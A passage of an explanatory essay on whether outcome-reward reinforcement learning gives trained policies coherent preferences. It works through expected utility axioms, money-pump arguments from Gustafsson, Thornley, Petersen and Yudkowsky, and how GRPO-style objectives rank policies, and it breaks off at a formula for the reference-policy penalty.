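# Does training on outcome rewards give a policy coherent preferences?

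## Rewards, preferences and the money pump

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, a scoring rule turns the result into a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the program so that behaviour with a high reward becomes more common. Decision theory is the study of how an agent's choices, beliefs and desires ought to fit together. Under its standard account, expected utility theory, a rational agent prefers the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the values the agent puts on the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

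According to an old argument, an agent with contradictory preferences will accept a series of trades that leaves it worse off by its own standards. A capable agent would therefore come to drop the contradictions and behave as if it maximised expected utility. Riley Harris, summarising a paper by the philosopher Adam Bales, cites Stephen Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) for the version about artificial intelligence. Reinforcement learning seems to apply this pressure directly, because it makes behaviour that leads to bad outcomes less common. It is less clear whether it removes all contradictions or only those that reduce reward during training.

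### Training on outcomes

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, which is a rule, here usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A trajectory is one complete run of a policy through a task, including everything the policy observed and did. The same policy can produce different trajectories on the same task because it chooses actions probabilistically and the environment may also be random.

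The return is the total reward that a trajectory receives. In a video game, the reward may come a few points at a time. *Poly-EPO* (2026), a paper on training language models to explore, gives a general formulation in which later rewards count for slightly less than earlier ones. An outcome reward is given to the whole trajectory for how it turned out, and the individual steps receive no reward of their own.

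A language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, is also a policy. Its situation is the text so far, and its action is the next token, a word or a piece of one. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) gives the usual example of a task for such a model: a maths problem that comes with its final numeric answer. Suppose the problem is to add the whole numbers from 1 to 20, for which the answer is 210. Training then follows the loop in *ReSyn* (2026), a paper on generating such tasks automatically:

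1. The model writes several complete solutions to the problem, say four.
2. A checking program looks at the final answer of each solution and returns 1 if it is 210 and 0 if it is anything else.
3. The training algorithm adjusts the network so that the solutions with a reward of 1 become likelier and the others less likely.
4. The algorithm moves on to another problem and repeats the steps.

The checker does not assess the reasoning. In *F-GRPO* (2026), for instance, the reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct. Many set-ups add a small reward for putting the answer in the required format. For programming tasks, a suite of tests replaces the stored answer. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) attributes strong results in reasoning and code to right-or-wrong rewards of this kind.

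The size of the adjustment depends on how a solution's reward compares with the others' rewards. Suppose one of the four solutions reaches 210, so the average reward is 0.25. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) describes GRPO, a widely used method that subtracts this average from each solution's reward and then rescales the results by their spread. The subtraction leaves the right solution with +0.75 and each wrong one with −0.25. Every token in a solution receives the same credit, so if the right solution contains an error and a second error that cancels it, GRPO makes both more likely along with the rest.

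If all four solutions are right, each earns exactly the average reward, so each gets zero credit and the problem doesn't change the policy. The reward can change a policy only where some trajectories earn more than others. The training algorithm therefore doesn't distinguish between two ways of behaving that always earn the same return, even if they differ in other ways.

### Reading preferences off choices

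A preference, in the sense that suits a trained network, is a stable disposition to choose one option over another. A policy has such a preference if it nearly always chooses the same one of two options when offered them many times, in both orders and in several wordings. Economists call these revealed preferences, and an observer can attribute them from a record of choices, without a theory of what goes on inside the chooser.

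According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains a choice, rather than the choice itself. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, call this view mentalism and the opposing view behaviourism. Mentalism treats preferences as being as real as electrons, while behaviourism treats them as merely redescriptions of behaviour. Francesco Guala takes a position between the two. He holds that preferences are dispositions that depend on beliefs, and that many different mechanisms can underlie the same disposition.

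The difference matters when the situation changes. Suppose two policies always take an apple over a pear. One internally estimates how good each fruit is and takes the one it rates higher, while the other takes whichever name comes first alphabetically. If the apple is relabeled "Zestar", an apple variety, the alphabetical policy switches to the pear. An observer who had tested only the original labels would have credited both policies with the same preference and wrongly predicted that the alphabetical one would still take the apple.

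According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), mentalists tend to class machines with plants and institutions, as things that have no states of mind but whose behaviour one can still interpret as choice. That is enough to begin the argument about coherence, because its axioms apply to any pattern of choices.

### Four axioms and a theorem

Preferences are coherent if they satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. The options they rank include lotteries, which are gambles with a stated probability for each outcome.

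- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two the agent prefers.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, there is some gamble between A and C that it finds exactly as good as B.

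Completeness requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or be exactly indifferent between them. An agent that is exactly indifferent between an apple and an orange will take the apple once someone adds a cent to it. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), which defends the axioms, distinguishes indifference from a preferential gap, where the agent has no preference either way and a small improvement or loss does not create one. If a preference is just whatever the agent picks, any agent that must choose satisfies completeness, because it always picks something. An observer can still find the gaps by testing whether an extra cent changes the choice.

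Independence is easiest to see in a case where people break it. The economist Maurice Allais devised one in the 1950s. A hundred numbered tickets go into a draw. The first choice is between $2,400 whatever the ticket, and a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. Many people take the sure $2,400. Now change both options so that tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing. Many of the same people switch to the gamble with the $2,500 prize. Yet the change was the same on both sides, so by independence it should have made no difference. (Whether the switch is irrational is a matter of long dispute.)

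In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over gambles satisfy all four axioms if and only if each outcome can be given a number, its utility, such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The preferences determine these numbers except for the choice of a zero and a unit, as with temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

The *Decision Theory* entry shows where the numbers come from. Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and one in Bangkok to one in Amsterdam. They are also indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam is assigned 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must be 3/4. If Amsterdam is assigned 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok must be 4. Both scales describe the same preferences. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, wrote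 out the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks each step.

People attribute much to the theorem that it does not prove. It does not show that any actual agent satisfies the axioms, and on its own it gives no reason to satisfy them. A coherent agent also need not store a utility function and consult it before acting. Harris describes expected utility maximisation in AI systems as a way for observers to understand and predict decisions, and the system need not represent utilities or probabilities at all. The theorem covers gambles with given probabilities. Leonard Savage later proved a counterpart for agents that must rely on their own beliefs about probabilities. The theorem also leaves open what counts as an outcome, so an observer who can describe outcomes as finely as they like can make almost any behaviour fit the axioms.

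### Three trades

The best-known reason to obey the transitivity axiom is the money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it worse off by its own preferences. The *Preferences* entry credits the basic idea to Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and a fuller version to Donald Davidson and colleagues in 1955.

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 1 coin to swap any item for one it prefers. It starts with A and 10 coins. A trader offers C for A plus a coin, and the agent accepts, leaving it with C and 9 coins. The trader then offers B for C plus a coin, and the agent has B and 8 coins. Finally, the trader offers A for B plus a coin, and the agent is back to A with 7 coins. The trader can repeat the cycle, and after three rounds in total the agent has A and 1 coin.

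The agent ends up worse off by its own preferences, since it would rather have A and 10 coins than A and 7. The pump assumes that the items can be combined with money and that at every stage the agent will pay some sum, however small, for the swap (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). For a consumer's recorded purchases, *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2026) proves that the most a trader can extract with a pump equals the least utility, in money terms, that the consumer must be wasting.

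The agent in this story also judges each offer as if it were the last. If it knew the whole plan, and knew that one refusal ends the offers, it could work backwards. It would accept the third trade, so accepting the second would leave it with A and 7 coins, while refusing would leave it with C and 9. It prefers C, so it would refuse the second trade, having paid 1 coin for something it prefers to what it started with.

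Gustafsson answers with a pump that works even on an agent that looks ahead. The agent has A, and it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The trader first offers to go away for one coin, leaving the agent with A. If the agent refuses, the trader offers B in exchange for A, with no fee. If it refuses again, the trader offers C in exchange for A, also with no fee, and then stops. The agent reasons that it would accept C at the last step, so the middle step is a choice between B and C, and it would take B. The first step is therefore a choice between B and A minus a coin. Because the agent prefers A to B by more than a coin, it pays. It loses the coin because its preferences are cyclic, although it could have kept A for free by refusing every offer.

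### From the pump to trained systems

The step from this example to a prediction about trained systems requires three separate claims. According to Harris, Bales divided the argument in a similar way and rejected every part.

**Avoiding exploitation requires coherent preferences.** An agent with cyclic preferences loses money in the three trades, but a cycle is one way of violating one axiom. The full conclusion requires showing that violating each of the other axioms leads to a comparable loss. Gustafsson thinks he has shown this kind of loss for completeness, transitivity and independence, but concedes that he has only something close to it for continuity.

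An agent may stay incoherent even if it could lose money as a result. Katja Grace's *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (AI Impacts, 2021) lists conditions for the possibility of loss to reform an agent: the agent can detect the flaw, the realistic chance of loss is large enough to matter, the loss motivates it to become coherent, and it can alter its own preferences. Grace adds that similar conditions might hold for an outside party with power over the agent, such as its creators.

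Outcome training changes a policy from outside, so the policy need not notice a cycle in its own preferences or want to be rid of it. The cycle can still lose reward. If a training task hands out 10 coins and the return is the number left at the end, going once round the cycle earns 7 and refusing every trade earns 10, so the algorithm can reinforce refusing. If no training task offers those trades, the cycle loses no reward.

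**Coherent preferences do not guarantee that a system is goal-directed.** A goal-directed system chooses actions because they lead to some outcome, and changes them when another route leads there better. Grace, following the AI researcher Rohin Shah, points out that any history of behaviour is coherent for an agent whose utility function ranks that exact history highest, even if the agent just lies on the ground and twitches. She still expects that systems which become more coherent will usually become more goal-directed too, because an agent that works for something at one time and against it at another wastes much of its effort.

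## Whether avoiding exploitation requires a utility function

An agent that no trader can exploit has no cycles in its preferences. It is much less clear whether such an agent must also satisfy the other axioms, and so choose as if it had a utility function. Philosophers and AI safety researchers have examined the axioms one at a time, and the answer differs among them.

### The argument as its proponents put it

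Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless designers explicitly counteract them. One is to clarify their goals and represent those goals as a utility function. The text of his talk on the paper, Self-Aware Systems' *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), gives the example of a chess program that should also play checkers. Before each action, the program has to weigh one game against the other, and a utility function is a way to encode the weights.

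Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of advanced AI, made the case at length in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). His central idea is the dominated strategy, a way of acting that does strictly worse than some alternative by the agent's own standards. In an example he borrows from Omohundro, someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose will waste time taking taxis in circles between the three cities.

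A dominated strategy can also come from trading at inconsistent rates. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then 1 orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, 3 apples fewer than she started with. No fixed exchange rate justifies all three trades, because the first is worthwhile only if an orange is worth at least 4 apples, and the second only if it is worth at most 2. Yudkowsky claims more generally that when no consistent rates can explain someone's trades, some rearrangement of the trades would have brought that person more of what they want. Utility is a common unit for expressing such rates.

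Applied to AI, the argument runs as follows:

1. For every way of violating an axiom of expected utility theory, there is a series of offers that leaves the violator worse off by its own preferences.
2. Advanced AI systems will not act in ways that leave them worse off like this.
3. Advanced AI systems will therefore satisfy the axioms, and so will choose as if they maximised expected utility.

Yudkowsky doesn't claim to have proved the opening premise. He calls his demonstrations intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist, and for an actual theorem he refers readers to the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem. Roughly, Wald proved that any rule for choosing actions based on observations either maximises expected utility under some set of probabilities or does worse than another rule that maximises it.

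The philosopher Elliott Thornley criticized this step in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). Wald's theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, so it can't show that they must be. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't mention exploitation. A reader defending the essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* on the forum LessWrong had already complained that critics wrongly take von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem to be its basis. That complaint may be fair, but it doesn't prove that an agent's preferences must be complete. The premise therefore depends on money-pump arguments, and each axiom needs a separate one.

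### Having no cycles and being transitive

The three-item pump works on an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. It shows at most that preferences should contain no such cycle, and transitivity is a stronger condition. *Money-Pump Arguments* gives the example of a coffee drinker who cares only about taste. He is indifferent between one lump of sugar and two, and between two and three, because he can't taste the difference, but he can tell one from three and prefers three. The three-item pump doesn't work on him because it needs a strict preference at each step, and he has only one. Yet his preferences aren't transitive, and no utility function fits them, because one lump would need the same utility as two, and two the same as three, but three would need more than one.

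Gustafsson closes the distance by adding small amounts of money. Suppose the drinker would pay more than 2 coins to have three lumps instead of one. Then he has these preferences:

- He prefers three lumps less 2 coins to one lump at no charge.
- He prefers two lumps less 1 coin to three lumps less 2 coins, because the taste is the same to him and he keeps a coin more.
- He prefers one lump at no charge to two lumps less 1 coin, for the same reason.

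These preferences do form a cycle, so Gustafsson's pump for agents that look ahead applies to him. The derivation assumes that one coin always breaks an indifference, and Gustafsson concedes that this assumption is itself a special case of transitivity. His alternative uses gambles on a draw among three tickets:

| | Ticket 1 | Ticket 2 | Ticket 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble X | three lumps | one lump | two lumps |
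| Gamble Y | one lump | two lumps | three lumps |
| Gamble Z | two lumps | three lumps | one lump |

On ticket 1 the drinker prefers what X gives him to what Y gives him, and on the other two tickets he is indifferent between them. If he prefers any gamble that is at least as good on every ticket and better on one, he prefers X to Y. By the same reasoning he prefers Y to Z and Z to X, which is a cycle.

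Both derivations need the drinker to be exactly indifferent. If he instead has a preferential gap, meaning that he has no preference and adding or removing a coin does not create one, neither derivation yields a cycle. Full transitivity therefore depends on completeness. Without completeness, Gustafsson can still rule out any loop in which each option is at least as good as the next and at least one is strictly better. This condition is called Suzumura consistency, after the economist Kotaro Suzumura. The philosopher Richard Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, holds that it is all that rationality requires. He denies that rational preferences must be complete, and concludes that they need not be transitive either.

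### Trading across a gap

Suppose an agent owns a violin (A). It prefers A to having the violin and one coin less (A-minus), but has no preference between a certain bicycle (B) and either of them.

*Why Not Subagents?* (John Wentworth and David Lorell, 2023) describes an agent that prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either. No utility function can represent these preferences. If having no preference meant having equal utility, mushroom and pepperoni would each have the same utility as anchovy, and so the same utility as each other, but the agent prefers pepperoni.

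A trader can try to profit from an agent that has no preference between a violin and a bicycle. The trader offers the bicycle for the agent's violin, and the agent may accept. The trader then offers to return the violin for the bicycle and a coin, and the agent may accept again. If it does, it has its violin back but has lost a coin that it could have kept by refusing both swaps.

The agent may accept these swaps, but its preferences don't require it to. If it keeps the bicycle, the trader has only swapped a bicycle for a violin. Gustafsson accepts that this pump is not a plausible way to exploit anyone, but uses it as a step towards a stronger one. He argues that an agent that makes both swaps must have gone wrong when it gave up the violin, because the violin is no longer on offer when it chooses between the bicycle and A-minus. Whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the agent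 does afterwards. So giving up the violin is a mistake even for an agent that then keeps the bicycle, since the swap could lead to something worse than the violin and could not lead to anything the agent prefers to it.

Gustafsson then builds a pump that exploits this caution. A dealer makes four offers in sequence and leaves as soon as the agent accepts one. The agent knows all four in advance.

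1. Keep the violin and pay 1 coin.
2. Keep the violin and pay 2 coins.
3. Swap the violin for the bicycle at no charge.
4. Swap the violin for the bicycle and pay 1 coin.

An agent that refuses every offer keeps the violin and all its coins. Suppose instead that it reasons backwards from the last offer, and that a difference of 2 coins is too small to close the gap. At offer 4 it could choose either the violin or the bicycle less 1 coin. At offer 3 it can have the bicycle for free. It would accept, because refusing can't bring anything it prefers to the bicycle and might bring the bicycle less 1 coin. At offer 2 it therefore faces a choice between the violin less 2 coins and the bicycle, and again could choose either. At offer 1 it pays 1 coin for a violin it could have kept for free, because refusing can't lead to anything it prefers to the violin less 1 coin and might lead to the violin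 less 2 coins.

Thornley proposes that an agent never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. In the two-swap version, the agent gives up the violin for the bicycle and then refuses A-minus, because A-minus is worse than the violin. The rule also removes the danger that made the agent pay when it faced the four offers. Once it has refused the free bicycle, it won't take the bicycle less a coin, and once it has refused to pay 1 coin, it won't pay 2, so it can turn down all four offers without risk.

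Thornley also argues that the rule never makes the agent act against a preference. Suppose the agent turned down A and now has to choose between B and C. It prefers B to C, but the rule forbids B because B is worse than A. If the agent's strict preferences are transitive, C is also worse than A. Both remaining options are then worse than A, so an agent that looked ahead would never have turned A down. The argument assumes that the agent knows which trades are coming and can reason backwards from them.

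Alice can use the rule too. Suppose she prefers one basket to another only if it has at least as much of both fruits and more of one. After two trades she has 2 apples and 2 oranges, and she refuses to trade them for 5 apples and 1 orange, because that is worse than the 8 apples and 1 orange she gave up earlier. She prefers none of the baskets she has had, or could still have, to the one she keeps. Her final choice still fits no fixed exchange rate. Two of each is better than 8 apples and 1 orange only if an orange is worth at least 6 apples, and better than the 3 oranges she held in between only if an orange is worth at most 2. Yudkowsky's claim does hold if she can split the trades. By making half of the first trade and stopping, she would have had 4 apples and 2 oranges.

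The rule requires memory. An agent that owns the bicycle must refuse to trade it for the violin less a coin if it once gave up the violin, but may accept if it has always owned the bicycle. A policy that sees only its current belongings and the current offer therefore can't follow the rule. A language model could, as long as its context still contains the earlier offers.

Gustafsson considers a similar rule, on which an agent sticks to its plan unless it prefers to depart from it. He agrees that this rule would block his money pump for completeness if rationality required it, but he can't see what would be irrational about departing. By the time the agent can choose the bicycle less a coin, the free bicycle is gone, and the agent has no preference between the remaining options. This objection has some force if the question is what rationality requires. It matters less for predicting what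 AI systems will do, because a system can follow the rule and avoid the loss whether or not rationality requires it to.

Sami Petersen gave a formal version in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). An agent is unexploitable if a trader can't use its preferences to force it into a sure loss. It is opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, which is harder to achieve. Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, applies to whole plans. At each step, the agent considers the plans still open to it and acceptable by its preferences, and picks one that its earlier judgements did not rank below the others. An agent that follows this rule has to compare plans as well as remember, which is more than Thornley's one-line rule requires.

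Under these rules, an agent that turns down the violin with 5 coins added and keeps its bicycle must from then on refuse the violin with 4 coins or fewer added, although it has no preference between that and the bicycle. As such refusals accumulate, the agent behaves more and more as if it had put a price on the bicycle. AI safety researchers call this trammelling. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that Petersen's rule only moves all of the trammelling to the moment when the agent settles on a plan, rather than avoiding it.

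### Committing to fill the gaps

Yudkowsky replied to Thornley in the comments under the post that whenever an agent has no preference between two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helped to complete a money pump, and he didn't expect the agent to object. He argued that this would secure completeness, and that the rest would follow from Wald's theorem. But an agent without a preference may also refuse a swap, and an agent that follows Thornley's rule refuses exactly those swaps that would complete the pump. Yudkowsky also pressed Thornley for a concrete example, and compared an agent with gaps in its preferences to a rock, which no one can exploit because it doesn't want anything. Thornley answered that an arbitrarily powerful agent can prefer A to A-minus while having a gap between B and each of them.

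Wentworth and Lorell make a better case for completeness. They argue that an agent with gaps in its preferences can gain, by its own preferences, if it commits to fill them. It may work this way for the agent in their pizza example, which prefers pepperoni to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either one. Suppose a coin toss decides which pizza it gets first. On heads it gets mushroom and can swap it for anchovy, and on tails it gets anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. If it swaps only when it prefers the new pizza, it refuses both swaps, so it eats mushroom half the time and anchovy the other half. If it commits beforehand to accept both swaps, it eats anchovy half the time and pepperoni the other half. It prefers this result, because anchovy is as likely as before and pepperoni has replaced mushroom. The committed agent acts as if it ranked pepperoni first, anchovy second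 and mushroom last, and that ranking has no gaps.

The simplest defence against the pumps is for an agent to trade only for things it prefers. Each trade then improves what it has, so it is safe from any sure loss, and it needs no memory. But the example shows that such an agent can miss gains. The gain exists only before the coin lands. Once the agent is holding a mushroom pizza, none of its preferences gives it a reason to take anchovy instead. To get the gain, the agent has to treat the possible evenings as parts of a single plan and know roughly how likely each one is.

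It doesn't follow that the agent needs complete preferences. An agent that never passes up a sure gain, as Petersen requires of an opportunistic agent, would also plan to accept both swaps, without changing its preferences. If offered only a swap of pepperoni for anchovy, it could still accept or refuse, whereas an agent that had adopted the full ranking would refuse. Committing to a plan settles the agent's choices only in the situations the plan covers.

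Defenders of the coherence argument also say that for any capable agent with gaps in its preferences, one can construct a simpler agent without gaps that is about as capable. That may well be true, and training for capability might produce something close to the simpler agent. But this is a guess about which systems are easier to produce, and the money pumps don't support it.

### Independence and keeping to a plan

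Yudkowsky builds his money pump for independence on a version of the Allais case. Many people prefer $1 million for certain to a 90% chance of $5 million. Many also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second pair is the first pair preceded by a coin toss that leaves the player with nothing half of the time.

In his pump, a switch is initially set to the certain million. A trader tells the agent that a coin toss will decide whether it plays at all. Before the toss, the agent prefers the 45% chance, so it pays a penny to set the switch to the gamble. When the coin comes up in its favour, it prefers the certain million and pays another penny to set the switch back. It has spent two pennies to end up with the same prospects it would have had if it had left the switch alone.

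An agent that looked ahead would keep its first penny, because it would foresee switching back, but Gustafsson's pump works on such agents too. In his version, the agent starts with the gamble, which gives it a 45% chance of $5 million before the coin is tossed. The trader offers to let the agent exchange the gamble for a certain $1 million, free of charge, if the coin comes up in its favour. If the agent pays a penny now, the trader will withdraw that offer. The agent knows that it would accept the million, so not paying would leave it with a 50% chance of $1 million. It prefers the 45% chance of $5 million, even less a penny, so it pays. It could have had that same chance without paying, by turning down the million.

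This pump doesn't assume completeness, but it rules out only agents whose preference reverses. Expected utility theory must also rule out an agent that prefers A to B but becomes indifferent once it mixes both with C. Gustafsson uses completeness and transitivity to extend his argument to that case, so someone who rejects completeness can resist the extension.

An agent could also escape by keeping to a plan. It refuses to pay the penny, resolves to hold on to the gamble, and turns down the million when the trader offers it. Philosophers call this resolute choice. Gustafsson goes through several accounts of how it might work and rejects them all:

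- If the agent still prefers the million at that point, it acts against its own preference, which he considers irrational.
- If the plan changes its preference, it has escaped by giving up the preferences that the pump was meant to discredit.
- If the plan makes it unable to accept the million, it has an extra option that the original problem didn't contain, and a trader can attach a price to that option.

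Resolute choice is more demanding here than it was with the violin and the bicycle. An agent with gaps in its preferences can keep to its plan without passing up anything it prefers, but an agent that violates independence has to turn down a guaranteed million that it prefers.

The objection applies differently to a trained system, because an observer infers the system's preferences from its choices. If the system reliably turns down the million after starting out with the gamble, the observer will record that it prefers the gamble in that situation. Its choice then doesn't go against its recorded preferences, which depend on how it reached that situation. Gustafsson regards this dependence as irrational, since a missed opportunity is a sunk cost by the time of the choice. This is a claim about how the system ought to choose, and even if it is right, the system still avoids paying the penny.

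### Whether advanced systems would avoid exploitation

The argument also assumes that advanced AI systems will avoid exploitation. Harris reports several reasons Adam Bales gives for doubting this. Many company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences even when every director is consistent. If one director ranks three proposals X, Y, Z, another ranks them Y, Z, X, and a third ranks them Z, X, Y, then two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. Such boards have survived despite strong competition. Animals also tend to choose more consistently than people do, although people are more intelligent, so greater intelligence need not bring greater consistency.

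Bales also thinks that consistency has smaller benefits and larger drawbacks than it appears to. A system gains nothing from immunity to trades that nobody will offer it. A system with perfectly coherent preferences can still lose its money to someone who knows more about the stock market. And no system can avoid every possible form of exploitation, because the computation is intractable. Yudkowsky grants the point about computation in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, but adds that if a system is much more capable than people, its remaining lapses in coherence may be too subtle for them to notice. That could be right about how such a system appears from outside, but it doesn't answer the point about unlikely trades.

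Bales has a separate objection about the continuity axiom. Gustafsson illustrates the axiom with someone who violates it. This person prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but won't accept any risk of death, however small, for the second bar. They will pay a fixed sum to remove a risk of death, however tiny. A trader who sells that protection almost always keeps the money and gives up nothing of value, but the buyer's loss isn't certain because the protection could prevent their death. According to Harris, Bales concludes that an agent can avoid every guaranteed loss and still fail to maximise expected utility. He adds that paying to avoid a tiny chance of something terrible may be appropriate when the stakes are very high.

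Bales argues that even if an AI system did maximise expected utility, knowing this would tell an observer little about what it will do because, as Shah also argues, any behaviour fits some utility function. Knowing how developers trained the system would narrow down the possible utility functions, but then most of the prediction would come from knowing about the training. Bales allows that a system might come close to avoiding exploitation in situations where exploitation is likely, such as dealings with people.

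### Possible trades and actual trades

To avoid being forced into a sure loss by a trader, an agent needs preferences without loops. If its preferences have gaps, it also needs a way to handle them, which may be as simple as refusing any trade it doesn't positively want. It must also avoid reversing its preferences when gambles are mixed, or else be able to keep to a plan. Its preferences don't need to be complete or continuous, so it doesn't need a utility function. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reach the same conclusion in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, and suggest that developers could build tool-like systems whose preferences are coherent within a task, though no single utility function represents them.

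The pumps also concern trades that could happen, with no claim that they will. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson holds that whether an agent is rational shouldn't depend on the situations it happens to meet, so it doesn't matter for his purposes that a pump is unlikely. He isn't trying to show that preferences without cycles are useful, or that cycles are likely to do harm. A proponent of the coherence argument, quoted in the appendix to *There are no coherence theorems*, likewise claims only that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will do worse in some situations, "though they may not arise".

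That is a reasonable position in a theory of rationality, but it gives little support to a prediction about trained systems. Gustafsson's money pump for preferential gaps needs a dealer who makes four specific offers in a set order to an agent that knows all of them in advance and isn't sure it would refuse the last one. A gap could reduce a policy's reward in this way only if a training task contained something with that structure.

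## What a trajectory reward asks of a policy

Outcome training puts some pressure on a policy to be coherent, even when the tasks contain no money pumps. The training objective ranks policies by average return, and any such ranking satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.

### Average return as expected utility

Outcome training aims at the expected return, which is the average return a policy would earn over a very large number of runs. To calculate it, multiply the probability of each possible trajectory by its return and add up the products:

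expected return = (probability of trajectory 1 × its return) + (probability of trajectory 2 × its return) + …

The reward determines each trajectory's return, and the environment determines what happens after each action. The policy controls only the probabilities of its own actions, and through them the probabilities of the trajectories. Its expected return is the sum of the trajectories' returns, each weighted by its probability. Because this sum is linear in the probabilities, picking between two policies at random before each task earns a weighted average of their expected returns. For example, if one policy earns 0.9 on average and another earns 0.5, tossing a fair coin before each task to decide which one to run earns 0.7 on average.

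This is the formula for expected utility, with return as the utility. The objective therefore ranks policies as an agent would if it valued each trajectory at its return. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, this ranking satisfies all four axioms. For example, it is complete and transitive because it orders policies by a single number, their expected return.

The Allais case shows how independence follows. Let the return be the number of dollars won. In the first choice, the sure option is worth 2,400 and the gamble is worth 2,409 on average. In the second choice, tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing, which lowers both averages by 1,584, to 816 and 825. The gamble is ahead by 9 both times, so a policy that maximised this return would take it both times, whereas many people switch.

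A policy with the highest possible expected return acts as an expected-utility maximiser whose utility function is the return. If the reward depends only on whether the output is judged right or wrong, the policy maximises its chance of being judged right. The utility function applies to whole trajectories, so the policy's choices between individual items can still look inconsistent.

Bales objected that any behaviour fits some utility function. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) similarly remark in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* that for any policy one can construct an objective that makes it the best. The objection has less force here because the designer writes down the return before anyone observes the policy, so an observer can use the return to predict what the best policy will do, and the prediction can fail.

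### What the best policy leaves open

Suppose a task allows three trajectories, A, B and C, with returns of 1, 0.6 and 0.2. A policy that takes them with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% has an expected return of 0.72. Moving probability from B or C to A always raises the expected return, so the best policy takes A every time. It would do the same if B had a return of 0.2 and C had 0.6, or if both had 0.99. Its behaviour on this task therefore shows its top choice but not how it ranks B and C.

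Training can correct how a policy orders B and C only if A is sometimes unavailable. If A is unavailable in one task out of ten, a policy that takes C instead of B on those tasks loses 0.4 on each, or 0.04 per task on average.

The size of the gaps between rewards matters even less often. With rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0.2 for A, B and C, B is worth the same as a gamble with equal chances of A and C, so the best policy would choose the gamble over B if the chance of A rose above 50%. This threshold affects the return only if some task offers a choice between B and a gamble between A and C. Without such a task, changing B's reward from 0.6 to 0.3 would leave the best policy the same.

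If several trajectories share the highest return, any division of probability among them is optimal. Right-or-wrong checkers routinely produce such ties. Ties also allow cyclic choices. Suppose X, Y and Z all earn 1, and each task offers two of them. A policy that takes X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X earns the full reward on every task, so it is optimal.

**Situations that never occur.** A trajectory with no chance of occurring adds nothing to the expected return. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, give an example with two states and two actions. An agent that takes action 2 in the starting state never reaches the other state, so no reward can favour one choice over another there. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, reply that two policies which always produce the same outcomes are equally good, and that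 a goal which ranks one above the other isn't about outcomes. That is a sensible view of goals, but people may put a trained system in situations that training never reached, where the two policies would behave differently.

A language model usually writes one answer per prompt, and each prompt may have its own grader, say one for maths problems and another for programs. The expected return is then an average over prompts. Since the answer to one prompt doesn't change the reward available on another, the best policy gives the best answer to each. Multiplying the maths grader's scores by 10, or adding 5 to each, doesn't change which answers are best. So the reward doesn't determine how many working programs one correct sum is worth, though a reader of the raw scores might think it does.

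GRPO divides each group's rewards by their spread, which cancels any constant factor. This largely prevents tasks with larger scores from taking up more of a network's limited capacity, as they might otherwise do. The exchange rate between two tasks' rewards does matter when the tasks share a trajectory. If an agent has time either to solve a sum worth 1 or to write a program worth 0.5, the best policy solves the sum and earns 0.5 more than one that writes the program.

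The return function is fully coherent, but a best policy's preferences may still have gaps, cycles and arbitrary trade-offs wherever these don't affect return in the training tasks. The claim that the best policy maximises expected utility therefore covers only the choices that the training tasks contain.

### The price of leaving the reference policy

Many training methods also penalise a model for moving away from its reference policy, which is the model as it was before reinforcement learning. Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, include such a penalty when they write out GRPO's objective. In simplified form:

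objective = expected return − β × divergence from the reference policy

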